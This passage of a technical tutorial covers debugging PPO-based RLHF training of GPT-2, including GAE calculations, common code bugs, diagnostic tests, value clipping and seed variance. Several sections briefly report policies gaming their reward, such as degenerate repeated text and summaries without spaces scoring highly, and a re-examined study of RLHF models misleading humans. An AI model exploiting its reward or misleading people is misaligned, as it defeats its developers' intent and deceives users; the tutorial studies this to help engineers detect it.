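However long warm-up runs, the initial policy may rarely produce the responses that matter later. In Shen and colleagues' data, only 5.0% of the initial policy's solutions longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. They therefore mixed in responses from stronger policies, and the resulting value model predicted better early in PPO, although it was also trained on a different amount of data. Mixing in such responses is much less likely to be necessary for twenty-token reviews.

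### GAE on five tokens

Suppose the policy writes "not great but still fun" and the classifier returns 0.9. The value head's prediction was 0.6 before the first word, fell after "not" and "great", and rose again after "but". If we ignore the KL penalty, the only reward is the 0.9 on "fun".

| | "not" | "great" | "but" | "still" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prediction before the token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
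| One-step error | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

For $\lambda = 0.95$, the calculation runs from right to left. "Fun" has an advantage of 0.3, "still" has 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.485, "but" has 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.485 = 0.661, and so on. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is 0.9 minus the prediction.

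The word "not" gets a negative advantage at $\lambda = 0$ and a positive one at the other two settings. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage depends on the value head, which predicted a worse review after "not". At $\lambda = 1$ it depends on the outcome, which was good. If most reviews starting with "not" do end badly, as the value head predicts, the good outcome was luck. An untrained value head's predictions are uninformative, so a low $\lambda$ is risky at the start of training.

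The table below isolates the score's direct contribution by setting all predictions to zero.

| | First of 5 tokens | First of 20 | First of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 81% | 38% | 8% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $\lambda = 0$, only the last token's training signal includes the score in the first round. The value head then learns to predict the score from the position just before the last token, and this prediction enters the previous token's training signal in the next round. The score reaches earlier tokens in the same way. This is slow, though it doesn't take one full round per token because the network generalizes across positions.

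Yuan and colleagues object to using $\lambda = 0.95$ for the value targets, because in a response of thousands of tokens the score contributes practically nothing directly to the early tokens' targets. They use $\lambda = 1$ instead, so that every token's target is the actual outcome, and keep 0.95 for the policy's advantages. This requires running GAE twice. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 for the value targets, the policy did about equally well with 0.95 and 0.99 for the advantages (41.3% and 41.9%) and worse with 0.9 (34.3%) and 1 (29.4%).

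Their tables don't show how much the separate value setting contributes. The run without it also scored 29.4%, and it matches the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both on three of four measures, so it probably used 1 for both. If so, no run combined a warmed-up value model with 0.95 for both, which is the comparison a student would want.

Shen and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value targets. For the policy, they use VAPO's rule, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,T)$, where $T$ is the response length. With this rule, about half of the score reaches the first token directly, however long the response is. The rule gives 0.967 for 20 tokens, so the usual 0.95 is close enough for the movie exercise. For 50 tokens it gives 0.987.

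### Why the discount factor is 1

The parameters $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ have different effects, even though they appear as a product in the GAE formula. A perfect value head compensates for any $\lambda$, because its predictions account for the part of the score that no longer reaches earlier tokens. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 changes what a perfect value head should predict, and therefore what the policy should write.

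Student code often inherits $\gamma = 0.99$ from a game or pole-balancing exercise, where the agent receives a reward at every step. When a single score arrives at the end, that setting penalizes length. Discounted back to the first token, a score of 0.8 for a ten-token summary is worth 0.73, while a score of 0.9 for a 50-token summary is worth 0.55. With negative scores, discounting favors longer outputs, because a bad result counts less the longer the policy delays it. Discounting also makes later KL penalties count less than early ones.

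OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 programs and both reproductions use a discount factor of 1. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) is an exception and uses 0.999. That reduces the score by 5% at the first token of a 50-token response and by 39% at the first token of a 500-token response, so even a value this close to 1 is not harmless for long responses.

### A score copied to every token

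The student tried GAE early in the project, in two runs with GPT-2 medium. The value loss exploded, the policy's entropy collapsed, and by about round 60 of 200 the reviews had degenerated into strings like "good to good to good", which the classifier scored at 0.95. The student explains in the write-up that GAE amplifies the reward and is unsuited to short sequences or sparse rewards. Training was much more stable after the student switched to one-step estimates.

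The write-up also mentions that the program had given the final score to every time step. This is the broadcasting mistake from the first section, and it explains the exploding values. A score of 0.9 repeated over 30 tokens adds up to 27 at the first token. When the prediction is still near zero, a target of 27 produces a squared error about 900 times as large as a target of 0.9 does.

The growth over time also fits. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and predictions of zero, the first token's target is about 14. As the predictions rise, the targets rise too, until both approach 27. The value head is correctly learning the rewards it was given, even though the growth looks like a runaway process on a graph. If these runs also normalized the scores, as the published code can, a response one standard deviation above average had a total of 30, and a response one standard deviation below had −30. At the first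 token, the value head can't predict which total a response will get, so the loss would have stayed high throughout.

GAE can't inflate the value targets by itself. When only the last token gets the score, each target is a weighted average of the score and later predictions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. One-step estimates wouldn't have fixed the problem either while the score was still copied to every token. Every target would start at 0.9, then all but the last would rise to 1.8, and after 30 rounds in which the value head learned its targets perfectly, the first would again be 27.

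The repair worked because the new function also used the score only at the last token. One-step estimates are GAE with $\lambda = 0$, so the student had changed both the reward placement and $\lambda$, but credited the improvement to $\lambda$. The right experiment is to set the rewards of all other tokens to zero and try GAE again, which the write-up lists as future work.

The damage to the text probably came through the shared network. All responses in these runs had the same length, so copying the score didn't change which response was best. But advantage whitening rescales only the policy loss, so the value loss kept its full size.

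Keeping $\lambda = 0$ also had a drawback, because every token but the last depended on the value head for its credit. Several of the student's later runs improved by only 0.10 over 200 rounds, and slow credit assignment may have contributed. The KL coefficient of 2.5 is a more obvious cause, because the run that lowered it to 1.0 and raised the entropy bonus gained about 0.65. With the score in the right place, returning to $\lambda = 0.95$ would mean changing a few lines of code.

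### Predictions off by one token

The prediction for a token has to come from the position before it, where the network hasn't yet seen that token. With a four-token prompt and 20 generated tokens, counting from 0, the right columns are 3 to 22. The student's code gets this right:

```python
values = values[:, prefix_len - 1 : -1]
```

It feels more natural to write `values[:, prefix_len:]`, which has the same shape and lines up with the tokens, but each prediction then comes from after its token. This shifts every one-step error and advantage one place to the left, so "not" gets the credit for "great", and "great" gets the credit for "but". The last token's advantage becomes the score minus a prediction made from the whole response, so it shrinks to nearly zero as the value head improves.

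The value loss doesn't reveal this mistake. It may even be lower than in a correct program, because each prediction uses one extra token. Training also still partly works, since neighboring tokens often deserve similar credit. One way to catch the mistake is to change the last token of a stored response and recompute the values. None of the values used to compute the advantages should change.

### Past the end of the response

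The value after the last token must be zero, but the network outputs a number there anyway, and a loop that treats every token alike will use it. If that number is 0.8 in the five-token example, the error for "fun" becomes 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1, and its target becomes 1.7.

This mistake can make the values grow without limit. No target ever corrects the prediction past the end, but it comes from the same head as its neighbors, so it tends to rise with them. If it equals the prediction before the last token, the target is always 0.9 higher than the current prediction, and the values keep climbing. With copied scores, they level off at the score times the number of tokens. You can therefore tell the two mistakes apart by whether the graph flattens near 27 or never flattens.

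For responses of different lengths, Lambert uses a mask that stops the calculation at the last real token. A compact version multiplies by the completion mask:

```python
adv = torch.zeros_like(values)
gae = next_v = torch.zeros_like(values[:, 0])
for t in reversed(range(values.shape[1])):
    delta = rewards[:, t] + next_v - values[:, t]
    gae = (delta + lam * gae) * mask[:, t]
    next_v = values[:, t] * mask[:, t]
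    adv[:, t] = gae
targets = (adv + values).detach()
adv = adv.detach()
```

The mask resets both running quantities to zero in the padding, so the calculation for the last real token starts with both at zero. Code for games often adds the predicted value of continuing when an episode hits a time limit. RLHF code shouldn't do this at the length limit, because the score, or the fixed penalty for an unfinished response, is already the final outcome.

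### Targets that carry a gradient

The two `.detach()` calls at the end make PyTorch treat the targets and advantages as constants. They make no difference if the program computed the values under `torch.no_grad()`, but they matter if it computed them with gradient tracking on.

With $\lambda = 0$, the value loss should move the first prediction in the example, 0.6, toward the second, 0.3. If the target carries a gradient, the loss also moves the second toward the first, so the head learns to make neighboring predictions agree instead of learning to predict the score. If the advantage carries a gradient, the effect on the policy loss is worse. The policy loss contains the advantage with a minus sign, and the advantage contains $-V(s_t)$, so the optimizer can reduce the loss by lowering the predictions indefinitely, without improving the text. Whitening removes the mean of the advantages,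 which hides most of this effect.

PyTorch usually catches the bug on the second gradient step, when it raises an error about going backward through the graph a second time. The correct fix is to detach, because setting `retain_graph=True`, as the message suggests, often silences the error but leaves the bug in place.

### When the value loss changes the text

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for the policy and the value head. OpenAI's 2020 paper compared this arrangement with a separate value network, which earned clearly higher rewards. The comparison may overstate the benefit of separation, because a separate network can also be initialized from the reward model, and the paper doesn't state whether this one was. It is still the most direct evidence available, and no one has published the same test on GPT-2 small.

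At that size a separate value model costs about 2 gigabytes, including gradients and optimizer memory. A student who can spare that should use one, since it removes a whole class of faults. A cheaper alternative is to detach the hidden state before the head:

```python
values = value_head(hidden.detach()).squeeze(-1)
```

The value loss then can't change the policy, but the value head is weaker because it has to use features GPT-2 learned for predicting text.

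When the policy and value head still share a network, the main control is the value loss coefficient $c_1$. The student raised it from 0.15 to 0.5 in one run, and the score improved by about 0.10, the same as without the change. Both runs barely learned, so this is weak evidence about the coefficient's effect.

A separate learning rate for the value head lets the new layer learn faster, but it doesn't stop the value loss from changing GPT-2's weights. The student used $10^{-4}$ for the head and $10^{-5}$ for GPT-2, so the value loss still updates GPT-2 at $10^{-5}$. Shen and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* also use a higher rate for the value model than for the policy, with ratios of 5, 2 and about 17. Their value models are separate from the policy, so the higher rate only makes the value model learn faster.

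Gradient clipping also links the two losses, though less visibly. The usual call computes one gradient norm over all parameters and, if it exceeds a limit, often 1, scales every gradient down by the same factor. In Shen and colleagues' value model, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first 10 updates. If the same happens when the policy and value head are clipped together, a total norm of 20 with a limit of 1 shrinks the policy's gradient 20-fold because of a layer that doesn't generate text.

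How much this matters is uncertain. Adam largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient. When Shen and colleagues raised the clipping limit from 1 to 10, the share of clipped steps fell from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final value loss stayed at 0.20. In a shared program, however, the scaling factor varies from step to step with the value error, and Adam doesn't cancel that variation. Clipping the value head and the rest of the network separately takes one extra line of code.

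### Value clipping

Many PPO programs limit how far a prediction can move during the updates on one rollout. They compute the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction clipped to within $\varepsilon_v$ of the old one, and take the larger:

$$L^{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_t \max\!\left[(V - G_t)^2,\; \left(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon_v) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

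Suppose the old prediction is 0.6, the target is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2. If the new prediction reaches 0.85, it is clipped to 0.8. The clipped error is larger, so the loss uses it and the gradient is zero. If an update instead lowers the prediction to 0.3, the unclipped error is larger and the gradient pushes the prediction back up. Writing `min` instead of `max` reverses which error is used, so a prediction that has moved far in the wrong direction gets no gradient to correct it.

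The value clipping range $\varepsilon_v$ is in the units of the reward, whereas the policy ratio has no units. Huang and colleagues used 0.2 in 2024, which is wide for a score between 0 and 1 but can be tight for a reward model's output. If a value head starts at zero and should predict 2.9, it needs at least 14 rollouts to get most of the way there, because it can move only about 0.2 per rollout. With clipping, the student's climb to 27 would also have taken well over 100 rounds, which would have made the copied scores harder to notice without correcting them.

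There is little evidence that value clipping helps. The ICLR catalogue of PPO details cites two studies on simulated robots. One found no sign of a benefit, and the other found that clipping hurts. In language models, Shen and colleagues use it, *Unlocking the Critic* uses it with a range of 0.5, and InternLM2's developers left it out, but none of the three reports a comparison. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found it stable in one combination of settings and harmful in others. A student reproducing OpenAI's numbers needs value clipping because the original code has it. Anyone else can leave it out at first, which also removes one possible cause of the value head learning too slowly.

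## How to find which part is broken

Many of the faults above produce the same graph, a score that hardly rises, so a student can't locate the fault from the graph alone, and guessing is slow. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that learned from human feedback. Training failed for a couple of months because of mistakes in normalizing rewards and pixel data, although the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine. Getting even a supposedly simple task to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

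Trying the first fix that comes to mind works well when a test takes seconds, but when a run takes ten hours, a handful of guesses can take a week. Rahtz made faster progress by doing fewer runs and choosing each one to distinguish between explanations already written down in a log. For a PPO program, this means starting with the quickest tests and using each one to rule out some causes before running the next.

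*Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (Achiam, 2018) advises newcomers to assume there is a bug before they adjust hyperparameters, provided their settings are close to published ones. The bug is usually a wrong equation, a calculation on the wrong distribution, or data sent to the wrong place.

### Checks that need no training

The first step is to test the code on inputs with known correct outputs, such as "usually, he would", for which the log-probabilities under GPT-2 small are published. The tests for the policy ratio and for padding are also part of this step.

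For longer calculations, a student can write a second, slow version straight from the formula and compare the two on random inputs. OpenAI's *Exercises* check one of the student's functions in this way, against a known-good implementation. A slow version of GAE for one unpadded response, with $\gamma = 1$, takes four lines:

```python
def slow_gae(r, v, lam):
    n, v = len(r), list(v) + [0.0]
    d = [r[t] + v[t + 1] - v[t] for t in range(n)]
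    return [sum(lam ** (k - t) * d[k] for k in range(t, n)) for t in range(n)]
```

For the review "not great but still fun", the slow reference function should reproduce the hand-computed advantages at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.95 and 1. The student can then pad a hundred random responses of different lengths into one batch and compare the fast function's output with the reference function's. Any difference larger than rounding error points to a bug in the loop, the mask or the treatment of the last token. The comparison can't reveal wrong inputs, such as values taken one position too late.

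A constant score tests how the pieces fit together. Set every score and every value prediction to 0.5, set $\beta$ to 0, and switch off all normalization and whitening. No response is then better or worse than predicted, so every advantage must be 0. With 20 tokens and $\lambda = 0.95$, common mistakes give recognizable numbers:

| What the program does | Advantage of the first token | Advantage of the last token |
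|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the score to every token | 6.23 | 0 |
| Uses the prediction past the end | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Loses the score | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| Discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$ | −0.06 | 0 |

The last quick check is to take one small gradient step on a single stored response, with every token's advantage set to 1 and the value loss and KL penalty left out. The response's log-probability should rise, and with an advantage of −1 it should fall. If it moves the wrong way, the loss has the wrong sign. If it doesn't move, no gradient is reaching the policy.

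### A reward with a known answer

The next tests train on a task so simple that the right result is known in advance. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends toy problems with known optimal returns because they expose extreme bugs. Achiam suggests keeping debugging runs under about five minutes.

In a widely recommended blog post on debugging reinforcement learning, Andy Jones argues for "probe environments", tiny tasks that each test one part of a program. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the open-source library AgileRL, includes a set of them. In one, the reward is always 1, and if the value predictions don't settle at 1, the fault is in the value network's loss. The equivalent test for GPT-2 keeps the constant score of 0.5 and trains only the value head, starting from an untrained one. It leaves out the policy loss because advantage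 whitening would magnify the small remaining errors in the value predictions into full-size advantages.

To test the policy, reward full stops. With a one-token response, this even tests the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a full stop earns 1, any other token earns 0, and the reference policy gives the full stop a probability of $p$. The best policy then gives it

$$\pi^*(\text{full stop}) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

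With $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the answer is 0.28. A program with a faulty penalty settles somewhere else:

| What the program does | Final probability of a full stop |
|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.28 |
| Applies the penalty in both the reward and the loss | 0.13 |
| Puts $k_3$ in the loss | 0.55 |
| Adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, or puts $k_1$ in the loss | Close to 1 |

Advantage whitening should stay off for this test too. Every token has the same total reward at the correct answer, so whitening would only amplify noise.

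When the reward is the number of full stops in a 20-token response and $\beta = 0$, the policy should end up writing almost nothing but full stops. Counting the full-stop token (ID 13 in GPT-2's vocabulary) is better than counting dots in the text, because GPT-2 also has single tokens for three or four dots, which can push a per-dot reward above 20.

If the count doesn't rise, the student can reward each full stop at its own token and set $\gamma$ to 0, so that each token is credited only with its own reward. If the program learns this version but not the original, the fault is probably in where it places the score, in GAE or in the value head. If it learns neither, the fault is in the update itself or in matching scores to responses.

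Testing whether a policy uses its prompt takes more than one prompt. AgileRL's probes for language models start with a fixed target digit, then make the target depend on one digit in the prompt, and then on two. A policy that ignores the prompt is right only about a third of the time in the later versions. But the probes give the reward if the target appears anywhere in the response, so a policy can also get the full reward by writing "1 2 3" every time. Some of AgileRL's scripts measure exact matches instead, which exposes this behavior.

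### A short run on the real reward

Once the full-stop run works, the classifier is the main untested part. Before training, the student should score a few hand-written good and bad reviews and check the average score of the first rollout. The student whose GPT-2 runs appear throughout reported starting averages of about 0.8 when rewarding positive reviews and 0.2 when rewarding negative ones. A positive-review run that starts at 0.2 is probably using the wrong classifier output.

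Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* shows the logs of a working GPT-2 run on the same kind of task. The run took about two hours on one GPU and generated 256 reviews per step. During the first ten steps the reviews' scores were spread widely, and later a solid band of high scores appeared. The average score doesn't show this change, so a histogram is worth logging. The program also saved prompts, responses and rewards at every step. Plots of the log-probabilities helped the developers discover that PPO was exploiting quirks in how the `transformers` library generated text.

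Achiam logs the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of rewards, lengths and value predictions. Rahtz found that the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, was a much more sensitive sign of progress than the reward. Hugging Face's trainer logs entropy on the rollout and again during the updates. If the second value is far below the first, the policy is changing a lot before it produces any new text.

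A successful short run doesn't rule out every bug. Achiam warns that code with a serious bug sometimes works in one environment, so promising results should be checked in a second. For the movie exercise, that means using prompts of different lengths and letting responses end early. Running several seeds comes last because it multiplies the compute needed for everything else, and averaging over seeds can't fix a wrong calculation.

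### From symptom to cause

The table is for runs that have already gone wrong. Its tests are meant to separate causes that look alike on a graph.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays flat | Scores matched to the wrong responses or lost in padding; no gradient to the policy; KL penalty too strong | Set $\beta$ to 0 and reward full stops. If the policy learns, suspect the penalty or the classifier. If not, suspect the update or the score's position. |
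| KL estimate stays negative | Tokens drawn from a different distribution than the one used for scoring; log-probabilities subtracted in the wrong order | Compute the exact KL at the same positions. If the estimate is about minus the exact value, the order is wrong. Otherwise, check the sampling settings. |
| KL explodes | Penalty with the wrong sign or no useful gradient; penalty too weak; steps too large | Load a drifted checkpoint, set all scores to 0 and train. If the KL falls, the penalty works and the settings are at fault. |
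| Clip fraction is exactly 0 | One update per rollout, which is harmless; stored log-probabilities used as current ones; very small steps | Print the largest deviation of the ratio from 1 after the first update. Exactly 0 means a fault, while a small number means small steps. |
| Value loss keeps rising | Score copied to every token; prediction used past the end; scores that really are becoming more varied | Plot the average prediction beside the largest score. Predictions far above every score mean that the targets are wrong. |
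| Responses never end | No EOS token in the fine-tuning labels; unfinished responses earn more than finished ones | Sample from the model as it was before PPO. If it doesn't stop either, repair the fine-tuning. If it does, compare the rewards of finished and unfinished responses. |
| The same words repeat | Log-probabilities not shifted by one position; a classifier that overrates repetition; KL penalty too weak | Compare the log-probabilities with the library's own loss. If they match, give the classifier a repetitive text and read its score. |

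Fixing a bug can make a run worse. Rahtz found that the dropout in the reward predictor was wrong, fixed it, and saw training break completely while the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. If the fix passes the quick tests, the student should keep it and look for a setting that had been compensating for the bug.

### How far to trust the thresholds

Lambert's 2026 course gives numerical ranges for a healthy run and calls them illustrative. Published runs can test some of them.

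| Quantity | Healthy, according to Lambert | Warning sign | Evidence from published runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip fraction | 5–30% | 0%, or above 50% | 0.46% early in training in OpenAI's 2019 program |
| KL to the reference policy | Gradual rise to 2–5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 | OpenAI aimed for 6 in its style tasks |
| Mean reward | Steady rise | Spikes or a plateau | Also rose in two runs that ruined the text |
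| Policy loss | Decreasing | Diverging or NaN | Begins at 0 on every rollout if the advantages are whitened |

The lower limit for the clip fraction is the least reliable. The 0.46% comes from the first two passes over the data, and the fraction may have risen later, but a student who raised the learning rate in response would be changing a program that already works. In a rollout of 2,560 tokens, 0.46% is about 12 tokens, so a single small minibatch may well contain none. The clip fraction is worth investigating if it is exactly 0 over many rollouts with several updates each.

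The KL limit of 10 is more reliable. It would have flagged both the spike of 17.5 that Huang and colleagues saw with GPT-2 XL and the worst runs in their 2024 study. However, the limit has to suit the task, because a drift of 0.2 per token gives a total KL of 4 over a 20-token review and 10.6 over a 53-token summary.

Lambert also expects the value loss to decrease, but in a healthy run it can rise for a while if the policy starts to write more varied text, because the scores then become harder to predict. The explained variance accounts for this. The best ranges for a student come from an earlier run of the same program that passed the quick tests and produced good text.

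### Matching a reference program

The strongest published method for finding the broken part is to reproduce another program's numbers. Learning curves can only show that two programs behave similarly, because random sampling gives them different texts from the first rollout. In 2023, Huang and colleagues removed that difference by replaying OpenAI's recorded texts and rewards in their own program.

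This is how they traced the remaining mismatch to the Adam optimizer. Both programs had used the same texts and rewards, so neither sampling nor the reward model could have caused it. The difference would probably not have shown up in learning curves for GPT-2 small.

The comparison was expensive because the old program worked on so few hardware setups. It split its batch across eight graphics cards and ran out of memory on a single card. It also ran out of memory on V100 cards with 16 gigabytes, and its version of TensorFlow didn't work on the newer A100s. That left eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour. One summarization run took almost four days, with the cards only about 30% busy, and cost just under $3,000.

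Huang and colleagues matched OpenAI's results only on the style tasks. They didn't reproduce the summarization results, and they describe the training as time-consuming and brittle. When they ran OpenAI's own code, the reward went up, but the policy overfitted and they had difficulty reproducing the "smart copier" behavior that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, in which the policy mostly copies sentences from the source text. Part of OpenAI's data had also been lost or corrupted, so they had to substitute similar datasets.

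A match also doesn't show that the reference is right. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's program mistakenly shuffles its data with the same seed in every process, and a faithful copy would have the same bug.

The method takes very little compute with GPT-2 small. A student can save one rollout from a program known to work, load it into the new one, and compare the log-probabilities, values, per-token rewards, advantages, losses and gradients in that order. The first quantity that differs shows where to look. Both programs should run in 32-bit precision with dropout off and start from the same weights, including those of the value head.

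Breaking a working program on purpose is also instructive. In one of OpenAI's exercises, students train a simulated robot with and without a hidden bug, using three seeds for each version, and then work out which hyperparameters would have concealed it. In the movie exercise, a student could copy the score to every token and see which graphs change. If none do, the program needs better logging.

### A bug or a bad objective

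If every test passes and the text is still terrible, the program may be correctly maximizing the objective it was given. For example, two 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues ended up producing summaries without spaces, which GPT-3.5 rarely preferred to human-written ones.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the two runs' KL divergences of around 50 and 85 lowered their total reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. To offset this, the policies' scores had to rise by about 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of the reward model's validation scores. They rose by more than that, since both runs still reached a higher total reward than the others.

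The reward model was a poor guide to summary quality. It chose the summary that people preferred in 63% of validation pairs and agreed with GPT-3.5 in about 40% of comparisons, which is below chance. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 in 73% and 77% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, so its disagreement with the reward model and its unfavorable judgments of the two policies are not fully independent evidence. However, a summary without spaces between its words is clearly a failure, regardless of GPT-3.5's judgment.

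To tell a bug from a bad objective, the student can load the saved checkpoint in a fresh script and recompute the total reward from the text. If the result matches the log and is higher than at the start of training, the optimization worked. If it doesn't match, the training program is maximizing something else. The student can then test the objective with a second classifier trained on different reviews. If scores rise on the training classifier but fall on the second one, the model is probably over-optimized. A stronger penalty, a better reward model or an earlier stop can fix this without changes to the PPO code.

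A bug can also be in the objective, and a correct optimizer will exploit it. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* re-examined a paper that had presented misleading answers as a natural result of standard RLHF, and found bugs that made the training setup unrealistic. One reader summed up the weaker conclusion as "if you implement buggy RLHF, you might get a misleading model". Recomputing the reward with the same faulty function wouldn't expose such a bug, so the student also has to read examples and check that their scores make sense.

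### What fifty single runs can establish

The student did more than fifty training runs to make GPT-2 write negative reviews, changing one or a few settings at a time and apparently running each setting once. Some of the conclusions are much better supported than others.

| The student's conclusion | Evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| A KL coefficient of 2.5 was too high | With 1.0, the score rose by 0.65, against 0.10 in five other runs. Runs with 0.75 and 0.5 reached the stopping point in 147 and 90 rounds. | Well, although the entropy bonus and later the clipping range also changed |
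| Removing "really" from the prompt hurts learning | Several runs without it gained only 0.10 to 0.15 | Fairly well, although some also changed the temperature or learning rate |
| A clipping range of 0.3 speeds up learning | A wider range learned faster than 0.2, and a narrower one more slowly | Plausible |
| Tighter gradient clipping and lower learning rates help | A few runs and some selected reviews | Weakly, since the KL coefficient also changed |
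| Larger GPT-2 models exploit the reward more | One run per size, with lower scores for the larger models | Poorly |

The result for the KL coefficient is convincing because the effect is large and continues in the same direction with each decrease in the coefficient. The evidence for the clipping range is weaker. With only one run at each of three settings, the results would come out in the predicted order one time in six even if the clipping range made no difference.

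The larger models' lower scores don't support the conclusion about model size, because a policy that exploits the classifier gets higher scores. A simpler explanation is that all four sizes used the same settings, although the student notes that larger models need different ones.

If the student's reward-whitening run only repeated the normalization already in use, it was effectively a second run of the previous setup, and its different outcome shows how much two runs with the same settings can vary.

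Nobody has published the variation between seeds for this exercise. If final scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, two single runs will differ by 0.05 or more about 48% of the time, even when the change between them has no effect. The averages will differ by that much 22% of the time with three seeds per setting, and 2.5% of the time with ten. Achiam recommends at least three seeds and preferably ten. A gain of 0.65 would stand out in any case, but many of the student's later comparisons involved much smaller differences.

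Runs of the same setup can also split into successes and failures, which an average hides, so it is better to plot every run than only the mean. Rahtz reran a setup that had worked once, and it succeeded in one of three attempts. A setup with a one-in-three chance of success fails three times in a row about 30% of the time, so even three failures don't prove that a new setting is bad.

Another problem is that the best of many single runs is likely to have been lucky. Achiam advises starting new runs for the final comparison and committing in advance to report the results, whatever they are. Fifty runs would be enough for the student to try ten settings with three seeds each, then run the best setting and the original with ten new seeds each.

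## Does debugging PPO build research-engineering judgment?

Working PPO trainers are free to download, so the usual reason for writing one is what the debugging is supposed to teach. People often call this judgment. In practical terms, a research engineer with good judgment can:

- notice that something about a run is odd, even while the score is rising;
- list the possible causes and rank them by how likely they are;
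- pick the cheapest test that separates the leading causes;
- tell when a result is solid enough to rely on.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz gives an example of the first ability. He found that feeding his network the differences between video frames, instead of the frames themselves, made a simple task work much better. He was tempted to move on, but he couldn't explain why the change helped so much. Taking differences had removed the static background, which led him to the normalization bug mentioned earlier. He also missed a multithreading bug for several months because he ignored a small, unexplained drop in frames processed per second.

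No published experiment seems to test whether debugging PPO improves any of these four abilities, so the case for it rests on indirect evidence.

### What learners say they gained

Rahtz planned three months of part-time work and needed eight. He used about 440 hours of GPU time and 7,700 core-hours on rented processors, plus time on his university's cluster, and spent about $850. Afterward he was more confident about recognizing common implementation mistakes, and his workflow was much better. He had set out to improve his research ability, but it had hardly changed. He concluded that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are interesting and tractable, and that reproducing a paper gives little practice at that. For someone who wants to improve at both engineering and research, he suggests extending a paper that comes with clean code.

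The four abilities above are mostly about engineering, and he did get better at engineering. But his account gives no reason to expect that debugging PPO will teach anyone which experiments are worth running.

*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes how another learner, junshern, spent about 360 hours over six months on OpenAI's introductory course, the first three months on prerequisites and the last three implementing algorithms. junshern was very pleased with the result but still felt like a beginner.

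Neither account shows what spending the same hours differently would have achieved. Both also come from people who kept going, and students who give up early rarely write about it.

Course designers argue more specifically that bugs in reinforcement learning code are often silent, a point both OpenAI and Lambert stress. That is a good reason to teach debugging, but not necessarily to have students build the whole program first. In an RLHF program, the reinforcement learning algorithm is one component of a larger system. Rahtz even advises against writing the algorithm yourself in such cases, because you can never be sure whether a bug is in the algorithm or the rest of the system.

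### Struggling first or studying solutions

Education research offers some support for learning through difficulty. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the idea of "desirable difficulties": practice that feels harder because the learner has to recall things and correct errors often produces more durable learning than smooth practice.

The closest experiments are on productive failure, in which students try to solve problems before anyone teaches them the method. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies and found that students who tried first learned 0.36 standard deviations more than students who were taught first. In the studies that followed the productive-failure design closely, the advantage was between 0.37 and 0.58.

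These results apply only partly to debugging PPO. In the experiments, a teacher explains the solution after the student struggles, whereas a student alone with a broken training loop may never get an explanation. The meta-analysis also found that teaching first worked better for skills that aren't tied to one subject, and ranking causes and choosing tests is arguably such a skill.

Research on worked examples favors showing beginners solutions early. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students who studied solved problems learned faster, and made fewer errors on similar problems, than students who had to solve the problems themselves. The advantage disappeared on problems with a different structure. A PPO student can be in the same position as a beginner in algebra. Someone who doesn't know that the value after the last token must be zero has no reason to suspect a nonzero value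 there, however long they look at it.

Spending hours debugging doesn't necessarily mean practicing good debugging. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra et al., 2026) reviews earlier studies in which beginners tended to change the code and rerun it without a clear hypothesis. Skill at writing code also didn't automatically bring skill at debugging. The student whose GPT-2 runs appear in earlier sections did more than fifty of them but still credited a fix to the wrong change when two had been made at once.

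Debugging PPO may also prepare people poorly for other kinds of research code, just as ordinary programming prepared Rahtz poorly for reinforcement learning. His usual way of debugging didn't suit long training runs, so he adopted habits such as keeping a detailed log and predicting failures. Those habits are probably more useful in other fields than his knowledge of particular bugs, but no one has measured this.

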